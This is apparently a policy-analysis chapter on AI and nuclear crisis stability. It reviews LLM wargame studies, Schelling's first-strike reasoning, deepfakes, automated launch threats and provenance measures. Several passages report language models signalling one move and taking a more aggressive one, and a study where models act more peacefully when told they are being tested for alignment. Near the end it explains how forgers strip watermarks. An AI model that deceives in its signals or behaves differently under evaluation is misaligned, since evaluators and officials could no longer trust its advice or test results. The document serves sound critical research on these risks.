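Researchers first looked at whether models escalate. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had each of five models run eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. All five escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly later. In the neutral scenario, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and about 7% of those of a GPT-4 version without safety training, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one. Lamparth, Corso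 and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, gave a simulated crisis near Taiwan to 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and had three GPT models simulate such teams. The models chose many of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A state that wants to test a message on a particular foreign leader needs a model whose responses do change with the character it simulates.

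### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a game to measure whether a player's words matched its actions, which neither of the studies above set out to do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

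Every turn had three phases. The model first assessed the situation, including how well the rival's past signals had matched its actions. It then forecast the rival's next move. Finally, it issued a signal stating what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at once, and each saw the other's signal and action only on the next turn.

Models chose their actions from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a number that the models didn't see. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, and all-out conventional war 100. A single tactical nuclear strike on a military target was 450, a threat to destroy cities 850, and an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1,000. The side that chose the higher-numbered option generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the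 game. At nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would push an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

### How often words and actions differed

Payne counted an action as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Rivals rated its signals highly credible | Average error in forecasting rivals |
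|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% | 149 points |

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at levels below 200, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500, and 60% of those above 500, were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne interprets this as Claude building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later.

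The numbering probably exaggerates the pattern. The low options are so close together that a model could announce a formal protest, send troops across the border and still be within 50 points of its signal. Between 250 and 950, neighbouring options are at least 100 points apart, so going one step further than signalled counts as a mismatch. Sorting the moves by how aggressive they were also selects those most likely to have exceeded their signals. A rival needs the reverse figure, how often a mild signal is followed by a severe action.

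The order of play limits what "deception" can mean here. A rival saw each signal only after the action, so a false signal couldn't mislead the rival about the move in progress and could only affect the sender's reputation.

In a game about regime survival, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19, Gemini forecast another conventional move, reasoning that "a clear-eyed reading says Alpha [GPT-5.2's state] is bluffing". GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", but a simulated accident turned them into an attack on cities.

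Payne presents this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation, though he leaves open whether the model planned it. In his record of turn 19, GPT-5.2's signal and its choice were the same option. Earlier threats that had come to nothing misled Gemini, much as Heuer suggested that a deceiver could dull watch officers with repeated false alerts. The record lists the action as 1,000, its level after the accident. If Payne calculated the other gaps between signal and action in the same way, some of the mismatches in his figures came from accidents rather than the models' choices.

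### Whether models saw through each other

The models were fairly good at judging how reliable a rival was in general. They rated Gemini much lower than Claude or GPT-5.2, and Gemini's words matched its actions least often. They were worse at noticing when a rival became unreliable. At nuclear levels, Claude habitually went further than it had signaled, and its rivals failed to adapt even though each turn's prompt included the last five turns of signals and actions. GPT-5.2 attributed the habit to poor self-control.

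Noticing a danger didn't always change a model's forecast either. In another game, Gemini's assessment included the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms were cover for a real strike. Gemini still forecast only a threat, and GPT-5.2's next move, again made worse by an accident, destroyed Gemini.

These results don't show whether models detect deception as well as they practise it. Payne never asked a model to judge whether a particular signal was false, so there is no detection rate to compare with the mismatch rate. The forecasts are the nearest substitute, and they also depend on guessing what a rival wants.

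Accidental escalations occurred on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its rival that an escalation had been unintended, although the set-up prompted it to consider doing so. Rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. In a real crisis, a government that relied on such advice might never tell the other side that an escalation was accidental, even though this could calm it, and might mistake the other side's accidents for hostile acts.

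### Deadlines and nuclear weapons

Nine games were open-ended, with only a general limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with deadlines. Its average action rose from 78, a little short of a full conventional assault, to 200, past the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with deadlines.

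The deadline may not explain all of this. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario, and some of the deadline scenarios were alarming in other ways. In one, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they read that all options had to be considered because the alternative was national annihilation. Running the same scenario with and without a time limit would be a cleaner test.

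Claude reached level 450 or higher in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Counting its game against itself twice, once for each side, GPT-5.2 reached that level in one of six open-ended games and in all eight games with deadlines. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents.

People have used the study's most quoted figure, 95%, to describe two different things. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, applies it to nuclear threats. Payne gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, and also as the share with tactical nuclear use. His count of "use" includes everything from 450 upwards, so it covers threats against cities even when nobody fires a weapon. The share of games with a nuclear strike may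 therefore be lower.

Actions at 450 or above also look less common when counted by move instead of by game. Payne lists 28 that were followed by another turn. Even if both players had chosen such an action on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 moves, or about 11%.

### How much the rules explain

A player that chose the milder option usually lost territory, and losing enough territory meant losing the game. So it is not very surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, a result Payne calls "somewhat alarming". Nuclear threats also worked badly. Rivals backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, though backing down would usually have lost them territory too.

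The prompts may also have encouraged deception. Payne describes it as spontaneous, and he didn't tell the models to lie, but he asked them every turn for a signal and a separate action, and had them rate the rival's honesty. He also described one of the two leaders as cunning and unpredictable, so when Gemini played that leader and called its unpredictability a tool, it was partly repeating its prompt. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. This is good evidence that the models differ from each other, but much weaker evidence of how often any of them would mislead a rival under other instructions.

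*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports very different behaviour in a game with free-form moves. Two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave that state the explicit aim of settling the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They suggest that the objective caused the escalation. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame training text that contains a lot about coercive strategy and little about de-escalation. League and Dawson concede that a few runs of three games aren't enough to establish which explanation is right.

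The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how much a model escalates. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the game by Rivera and colleagues with one small model. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%. One small model is a narrow basis for their conclusion that calls to restrict such tools are premature, but the experiment does show that a model's tendency to escalate isn't fixed.

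### Tests with newer models

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that 12 later models, such as Claude 3.5 and o3-mini, escalated similarly to those in Rivera's study, though these later models are now old too.

Jensen and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 151 expert-written scenarios and asked each model to recommend a course of action. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threats were much more common, bringing the combined rate for threats and use to between 8% and 23%. GPT-5.2 was far more restrained as an adviser answering single questions than as a player facing defeat, though a rate per answer isn't directly comparable with a rate per game.

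The answers also varied from run to run. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The most recent of these experiments suggests that models behave more peacefully when they are told they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war. Adding one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3 on a 100-point scale, and scores fell for all 20 models. A defence ministry that announces its safety test in the prompt may therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't hold when the model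 is in use.

None of these experiments separated signals from actions as Payne's did. His figures on deception still rest on 21 games between three models that their makers have since replaced.

### What follows for advisers

Payne's study shows that a model can propose saying one thing and doing another without being told to deceive. An official who asks for a public statement and a military plan in the same request could therefore get a statement that doesn't match the plan, and might not notice, because people readily accept advice from a system that has been reliable. Comparing the two drafts is an easy check. The study also shows that restraint in one setting is poor evidence of restraint in another, so tests of an AI adviser should include scenarios in which it is losing and time is short.

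Officials should also vary the language and framing of their questions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear game in different languages, and Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Several models had refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

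The evidence is weakest for rehearsing a message on a simulated rival. Payne's models misjudged each other's moves even though they had a record of the rival's recent behaviour and faced another language model, which is probably easier for them to predict than a foreign leader. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, points out that in an open-ended wargame the model's language determines both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world. He argues that no such game should inform planning or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for that use. He accepts wargames as stress tests, however, and a rehearsal can serve a similar purpose. If the simulated rival misreads a draft, the drafters have found an ambiguity they can fix, but if it believes the draft, they have learned little about what the real rival will think.

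A simulated rival may also rely too heavily on the real one's public statements. Jensen and colleagues closely read a sample of answers, and a quarter of the ones given on China's behalf cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. That policy is a signal in Jervis's sense, and foreign analysts have long disagreed about whether China would keep to it in a war.

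## Effects on the incentive to strike first

A leader who expects an attack may strike first, hoping to lose less than by waiting. If the rival reasons the same way, each side's fear gives the other a reason to be afraid. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in a 1958 RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960.

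### The burglar downstairs

Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. A small risk seems likely to grow with every round of this reasoning, until they start a gunfight that neither wants.

Schelling's first mathematical model of this did not produce the spiral. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking irrationally, through madness, a misjudged interest or an accident, and assumed that both sides knew both figures. He valued peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, a simultaneous attack at 0 and being surprised at −0.5. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally, both do best to hold back, and each can see that the other will too. Fear of the other's fear makes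 no difference as the chance rises from there to 50%, but if it exceeds 50% for even one side, both attack at once.

The spiral came back when he gave both sides an imperfect warning system. A government that becomes more afraid will set its system to miss fewer attacks. By Betts's trade-off, it will also get more false alarms, any of which might lead it to attack by mistake. That puts its rival in more danger, so the rival adjusts its own system in the same way. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2% plus half of the other side's chance. Each side's chance rises from 2% to 3%, then 3.5%, and eventually settles at 4%. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, it settles at 20%.

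Both governments would be safer if they agreed to make their systems less sensitive. But as Schelling pointed out, neither can observe how long the other has told its officers to wait or how much evidence to require. AI doesn't make verification easier, since the alarm threshold of a machine-learning classifier may be a single number in a file.

### When striking first pays

A short formula captures one government's side of the choice. Let *L1* be its loss if it strikes first, *L2* its loss if the rival strikes first, and *q* the probability it gives to the rival being about to attack. Suppose that waiting costs nothing if the rival holds back. Striking then costs *L1* for certain, while waiting costs *q* × *L2* on average, so striking first pays only when

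q > L1 / L2

With losses of 80 and 100, the threshold is 0.8, and it falls to 0.5 if a first strike could disarm the rival and cut *L1* to 50. The rule is the same as *F* / (*F* + *M*), the earlier threshold for acting on an alarm. In the first example, *F* is 80, the loss from striking a rival that had no plans to attack, and *M* is 20, the extra loss from failing to strike before a real attack, so the threshold is 80 / (80 + 20), or 0.8. Schelling stated the criterion as odds, dividing the loss from attacking by mistake by the loss from mistakenly failing to attack.

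*Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a summary of the book, compares nuclear powers with gunslingers in the Wild West. The two cases are at opposite ends of this scale. A gunslinger probably survives if he fires first and dies if he fires second, so *L1* is close to zero and even the slightest suspicion is a reason to shoot. Two states that can each retaliate after any attack lose about as much by striking first as by striking second, so their threshold is close to 1 and only near-certainty would justify an attack.

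| Situation | *L1* | *L2* | Strike first only if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |
| A first strike could disarm the rival | 50 | 100 | 0.50 |
| The rival hides its retaliatory forces | 90 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Both sides hide their retaliatory forces | 90 | 95 | 0.95 |

### Deception that changes the belief, and deception that changes the losses

Faked or corrupted evidence moves *q* away from the truth. In the earlier example, an undetected forger left a leader believing that an attack was 91% likely when the correct figure was 50%. That is enough to cause a war if the threshold for striking first is 80%, but not if it is 95%.

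A first strike destroys fewer of a rival's retaliatory launchers when they are hidden, so the loss *L1* rises. If a government hides its own launchers, an enemy gains less by striking first, and the loss *L2* falls. Both changes raise the threshold, so Geist's fog-of-war machines could make nuclear war less likely even though their purpose is to deceive.

However, leaders act on the losses they expect, and those expectations may be wrong. Hidden launchers do not deter an attacker that does not suspect they exist. An attacker that wrongly believes its software has found every launcher may expect to lose 50 when it would lose 90, and may then strike at a *q* of 0.6. Decoys, by contrast, raise the loss an attacker expects, even if there are few real missiles, until the attacker learns to recognise the decoys.

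### What the formula leaves out

Waiting often leaves a government worse off, for example because it is losing a conventional war or expects its missiles to become easier to find every year. If waiting brings a loss of 40 even when the rival holds back, the threshold drops from 0.8 to (80 − 40) / (100 − 40), or about 0.67. In a 2025 paper for SIPRI, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer describe such a case, where a nuclear-armed state that thinks its conventional forces are inferior may be more inclined to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing.

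Leaders also have more than two options. They can disperse their bombers, call the rival or wait for another signal. In a crisis that lasts days, one of these is nearly always better than attacking. Some of these options change *q*, because a rival that sees bombers dispersing may prepare to strike. The formula also treats a state as one person with one set of beliefs.

The losses cover only the government's own side. If a leader also counted the millions of foreigners that a mistaken attack would kill, they would need far stronger evidence before striking. Nobody can estimate *L1*, *L2* or *q* for a real crisis with much confidence. The formula can show whether a new technology raises or lowers the incentive to strike first, but it can't predict whether anyone will attack.

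### The case that AI makes miscalculation more likely

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), a Foreign Affairs article, describes how a fake might contribute to a nuclear launch. Officials trying to verify a warning look at foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news as well as satellite data. Donald Trump sees deepfakes on his phone and sometimes reposts them. An American president can order a nuclear attack without consulting anyone, and nobody can recall a land-based missile after launch.

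On this account, the fake could supply a false explanation for something a satellite has correctly detected, such as a Russian missile test or a Chinese live-fire exercise. Material like a 2023 deepfake in which Vladimir Putin seemed to interrupt state television to announce full mobilisation could do this. An officer who had just seen it would already think an attack more likely when the next ambiguous launch appeared on the screen.

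Dumbacher also wants to keep AI out of nuclear early warning. There have been no nuclear attacks since 1945, so developers would have to train a detection model on missile tests, space tracking and synthetic data. Such a model could give a false alarm, and its operators might not be able to find out why.

Chernavskikh and Palayer are more concerned about AI used outside nuclear weapons systems. Faster decision-support systems may push commanders to react faster, and recommendations whose basis nobody can examine may bias them towards acting. Nuclear and conventional forces also share equipment. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander system can launch missiles with either kind of warhead. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both kinds of force. The attacker might only want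 an advantage in a conventional war, but the victim could conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under attack, and its estimate of *q* would rise sharply even though none of the evidence was false.

These dangers are plausible, but some are stated more strongly than the evidence supports. Dumbacher writes that AI "can already deceive leaders into seeing an attack that isn't there", but there is no public record of it doing so. The nearest known case, the false report about a Chinese ship, concerned cargo rather than an attack, and officials checked it in time. Dumbacher also writes that people with average familiarity with AI tend to defer to machines. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with middling knowledge of AI did rely on an algorithm more than others did, but they still kept their own answer about three-quarters of the time.

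The American system also has some protection against a brief deception. Satellite and radar data would contradict false evidence of an attack, and, as Dumbacher notes, current policy lets a president wait until an enemy weapon has landed before deciding. Other countries have fewer sensors and less time. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so their missiles would arrive within minutes, though according to SIPRI a state may hesitate to use nuclear weapons where the fallout could drift back over its own territory.

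### The case that AI improves warning

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), the political scientist and former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sets out an optimistic case alongside the pessimistic one. If software recognises a launch sooner, the leader has more of the missile's flight time left to think. In November 1979, a conference took six to eight minutes to dismiss a false warning of an attack. Halving that would give a president three or four more minutes, which is a lot when the total is under half an hour. Software could also prevent some of the mistakes people make because they are tired, angry or badly trained.

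Horowitz doubts that armed forces would adopt dangerous systems as readily as pessimists assume. Commanders want equipment that works, test it heavily and dislike giving up control over weapons of mass destruction. They know that developers have almost no real data on nuclear attacks, which gives them a reason to keep people in charge.

In crises that last for days, AI may help more by improving estimates than by saving minutes. For example, analytic tools reportedly clarified activity at Pakistani bases, and a more accurate *q* gives a government less reason to raise its alert level. Nobody can show what the analysts would have concluded without the tools, but the benefit is at least as well documented as most of the harms.

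Better warning can make both sides less safe. Schelling noticed that some improvements to a warning system lead to more false alarms because of how governments choose to use them. Suppose new software produces fewer false alarms at the current level of sensitivity. A frightened government may then raise the sensitivity so far that false alarms become more frequent than before. This is sensible from its own point of view, but it makes the government more likely to attack its rival by mistake.

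Leaders may not get the extra minutes either. If both sides expect AI to speed up conventional war, each may fear losing before it can make a considered decision. Horowitz warns that this fear could push states towards launching on warning or giving local commanders advance authority to fire. In Payne's simulated crises, GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline than in those without one, which suggests that AI advisers could add to the pressure.

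The most serious objection is that surveillance used for warning is also useful for targeting. A picture showing that Pakistan's aircraft are on a routine exercise also shows where they are parked. It gives India a more accurate *q* but also lowers the loss India could expect from striking first, and Pakistan knows this. The picture is reassuring on balance only if Pakistan has enough other forces that India can't find.

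### When nobody believes a reassurance

Schelling observed that if the householder and the burglar could talk and check that they understood each other, an informal agreement not to shoot would hold, since neither would gain by breaking it. This applies only while both know that an irrational attack is unlikely. Governments in a crisis try to reach a similar understanding by telephone.

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 70% chance that a rival will attack, and would strike first if that estimate were above 50%. The rival's president calls to explain that the missile brigade is on its yearly exercise. If a government with no plans to attack is five times as likely to make such a call as one that is about to attack, the estimate falls to 32% and the leader waits. If fear of impostors reduces that factor from five to two, the estimate falls only to 54%, and striking first still appears to be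 the better choice, even though the call really came from the president.

According to the Lowy Institute, an impostor has already imitated the voice of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, to try to get information from his counterparts. Any minister who has heard about this has reason to doubt a genuine call.

Governments can limit the damage from faked calls by calling back on a secure line, and even a genuine call was never strong evidence of peaceful intentions. Hitler gave many false reassurances in person. But in a crisis, a leader may have only words to explain an accident or an unannounced movement, because the explanation is often needed within minutes, before any launchers can be pulled back.

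### True warnings ignored, and surprise made easier

The same doubt can help a government that really is preparing to attack. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* explains the liar's dividend using Trump's claim during the 2024 election campaign that pictures of large crowds at Kamala Harris's rallies were AI-generated. Thousands of people had attended those rallies. A government massing troops in a closed border area could claim that a villager's video was AI-generated too, and far fewer witnesses could contradict it.

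Distrust of good software would have a similar effect. Horowitz expects a *trust gap* after the first disappointments with a new technology, when it has improved but its users haven't noticed. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loaders to repeating rifles, even though the repeaters were already reliable. Staff in a warning centre might similarly dismiss a correct alert because an earlier version of the program had performed badly. Horowitz adds that slightly too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, because it guards against automation bias.

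A victim that ignores a warning is less likely to strike first, which reduces the danger in one respect. But deception can also make striking first more attractive to the attacker. Suppose an attacker would lose 50 if it caught the rival with its bombers on the runway, and 90 if the rival was alert. With a one-in-four chance of surprise, its expected loss is 80. If AI-assisted deception raises that chance to three in four, the expected loss falls to 60, and the threshold for striking first falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

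Schelling concluded from this relationship that even a state with no wish to attack may be safer if it can't surprise its rival, because a rival that doesn't fear surprise has less reason to strike first. The state might even gain by paying for its rival's warning system. Schelling compared the two states to business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

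Surprise is a bigger problem in a conventional war than in a nuclear one, because a nuclear attacker that catches every bomber on the ground still has to expect retaliation from submarines at sea. Ukraine's invasion of Kursk shows that an army can achieve surprise with very little help from AI.

### Third parties

Every channel so far involves two rivals, but a third party may want them to fight. Schelling mentioned that a mischievous third party could provoke a war by staging an act whose author was unclear, an idea he took from Arthur Lee Burns's 1959 writing on "catalytic war". At that time the third party might have needed a bomb or a submarine. Byman, Gao and colleagues write in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) that nearly any actor in a conflict can now generate realistic audio, video and text of its opponent's leaders. A group outside the conflict can do the same with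 the leaders of both sides.

The hoax call that put Pakistan's forces on alert in 2008 is the best evidence that manipulating a state's perceptions can work. Dawn reported a year later that investigators had identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant who was in a Pakistani prison at the time and wanted to raise tension with India.

Provocation by an outsider also makes a normal test for deception unreliable. An analyst who suspects deception asks what the rival would gain by sending a threatening message. If the rival would gain nothing, the analyst may conclude that the message is sincere, even though an outsider sent it. A government that knows about such provocations can also blame its own attack on an unknown third party.

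A belligerent can also try to confuse others about who did what. In October 2022 Russian officials claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. Polina Sinovets argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that this campaign, which included deepfakes, risked a war between NATO and Russia. The United States, Britain and France, the governments Russia most needed to convince and those best able to check the claim, rejected it almost at once. International inspectors visited the sites in Ukraine and found no sign of work on a dirty bomb.

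A provocateur succeeds only if it can push a state's *q* above the threshold, so it needs an existing crisis and two states with something to gain by striking first. Schelling's 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* made survivable forces central to the defence against false alarms and mischief. A government that can still retaliate after an attack has time to find out who was responsible.

### Confidence in second-strike forces

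For Horowitz, too, the effect of AI depends on how confident a state is in its *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. He expects confident states to have little interest in risky uses of AI, such as fully automated early warning or nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. States that fear losing their weapons or leaders in a first strike may accept the risk of an accident in return for speed. He considers North Korea and perhaps Pakistan more likely to be tempted.

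AI could also weaken that confidence. Drones might follow mobile launchers continuously, and sensors in narrow seas, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, might detect submarines on their way to patrol. Horowitz thinks the practical obstacles are large. An attacker would struggle to find every launcher and hit it before it moved, and underwater vehicles have small batteries and can't easily communicate.

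The incentive to strike first depends on how many missiles each side has as well as how well they are hidden, which complicates arms control. Schelling warned that concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual argument for disarmament. Suppose each missile has an even chance of destroying one of the rival's. If each side has ten, about five survive a first strike, but if each has 200, about 100 do. Lowering the limit on missiles could therefore make striking first more tempting.

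Russia fits Horowitz's argument poorly. It has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and missile submarines at sea, yet it has been working on Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. Horowitz calls this "a large caveat" and suggests that Russia relies more on nuclear weapons because it sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's. He adds that autocrats may prefer machines because they distrust their own officers. Both explanations are reasonable, but with only nine nuclear-armed states and several possible causes, it will be hard to tell which one matters. He acknowledges that the evidence doesn't yet exist to settle whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely. His argument is most useful for identifying which states to worry about, namely those whose forces are few, easy to find or close to the enemy.

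### Automated threats

A leader might also automate a nuclear launch to frighten an adversary. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that a leader can make the threat more believable by giving the decision to a computer that would launch regardless of the consequences. The paper compares this to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the car.

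The Soviet Union built a similar system for defence, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. It used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and couldn't reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Schwartz and Horowitz asked whether a more fully automated system could help an aggressor.

British participants were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked the invading troops with missiles or aircraft. In one version he kept control of the decision to launch, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

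| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO attacked? | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it reduce support for attacking? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No |

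In the first survey, the share strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9% to 20% when the threat was automated. Still, 42% to 47% of participants supported military action, depending on the version. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, which may be why the automated threat had a weaker effect on support.

The politicians' answers are the most relevant and the most puzzling, because automation made them more willing to back down but did not make them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought giving in to a machine would be easier to explain to voters. They call their evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Near its start, their later article *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports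 more simply that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down, which fits the first survey better than the other two.

The experiments also removed the question of deception by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In Jervis's terms, this turned Putin's announcement from a signal into something close to an index. A real leader could announce a system that didn't exist or that nobody had activated, and might stage a test to support the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz think even partial belief in the claim could help the threatener. Partial belief would also leave the target wondering whether a fault could start a war at any moment.

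An automated system makes retaliation more certain, which raises *L1* in the threshold formula and discourages a first strike. But a system that might misfire also raises the rival's *q*, because Schelling's figure for irrational attacks includes accidental launches. Even if the threshold stays high enough to prevent a deliberate first strike, an accidental launch can still happen. A third party could also provoke a launch by deceiving only the sensors, without having to deceive a president.

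Most nuclear-armed governments seem to find automated retaliation too dangerous. An essay in War on the Rocks describes a consensus among them that the risk of an accidental exchange outweighs any benefit. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points to an American law calling for a human in the loop, the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, and the lack of any nuclear wars to train a model on. It argues that leaders will always keep such a political decision for themselves. But Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia hasn't made the public commitment to human control that the United States, China, Britain and France have. The lack of training data also isn't much of a barrier, since Perimeter ran on fixed rules and needed none.

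## Measures that protect warning and communication in a crisis

Of the available safeguards, governments most readily promise to keep people in charge of a nuclear launch. This protects only the decision, the last of the four stages a warning passes through, and leaves collection, processing and interpretation as exposed as before. Safeguards also differ in speed. Software can check a digital signature in a second, while an analyst may need hours to trace a claim back to an intercept. A review of a country's nuclear systems takes so long that it must finish before a crisis begins.

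| Measure | Stage it mainly protects | How long it takes to help |
|---|---|---|
| Signed recordings | Collection | Seconds, if the file still carries its record |
| Watermarks and fake detectors | Collection | Seconds, with many errors |
| Tests against deception | Processing | Months or years beforehand |
| Independent sensors | Processing | Minutes |
| Tracing a claim to its source | Interpretation | Minutes to hours |
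| Hotlines and launch notices | Interpretation | Minutes to a day |
| Fail-safe reviews | All four | Years between reviews |
| Promises of human control | Decision | No delay, but no help with bad evidence |

### Signed pictures

A coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC developed C2PA, the main provenance standard. A camera that supports it keeps a secret number, the private key, in a protected chip. If a villager films missile launchers with such a camera, its software reduces the file to a short code called a hash, which changes if anyone alters a single pixel. The software then uses the private key to sign a record of the hash, the time and the device. An analyst can use a matching public key to confirm that the record came from that camera and that the hash still fits the file. Editing programs can add signed entries that show changes such as cropping.

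Anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and many social media sites discard it when a user uploads a file. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was synthetic. A forger can also use a model that never attaches a record. Either way, the analyst gets a clip that is unsigned, as nearly all clips are.

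The lack of a signed record is weak evidence that a clip is fake until signing is common. Suppose 2% of genuine clips carry a valid record and no fakes do. A fake is then only about 1.02 times as likely as a genuine clip to lack one. If 90% of genuine clips carried a record, a fake would be 10 times as likely to lack one, and a missing record would be good reason for suspicion.

A valid record can still accompany a misleading picture. A camera will sign a photograph of an inflatable decoy launcher. Keys and cameras also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one model's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture the camera had not taken. A government that owns the camera can also sign any picture it chooses.

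Signing therefore does more for signals than for indices. When a president records a reassurance, the rival's analysts mainly need to know that it came from the president's office, and a signature can show that even if the president is lying. When a picture shows a burning airbase, they need to know what happened there, which a signature alone can't show. The Gabon case falls between the two. A signature from the presidential press office would not have reassured soldiers who thought the office was hiding the president's condition.

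Satellite companies that withhold images during a war could still publish a hash of each image on the day it was taken. Anyone could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the image since. This would help historians and inspectors more than a minister who had to make a decision that week.

### Watermarks and detectors

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern that a model adds to the pixels as it generates a picture. Software designed to detect the pattern can often find it even after someone has cropped or compressed the file. A watermark is more durable than an attached record, but a determined forger can remove it. One method is to add random noise to the picture and have a second AI model redraw it, which removes the pattern while preserving the scene. An intelligence service can avoid adding a watermark in the first place by deleting the watermarking code from an open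 model and running it on its own computers. Watermarks mostly catch careless people, such as whoever left the Gemini logo on the picture of burning Qatari oil fields.

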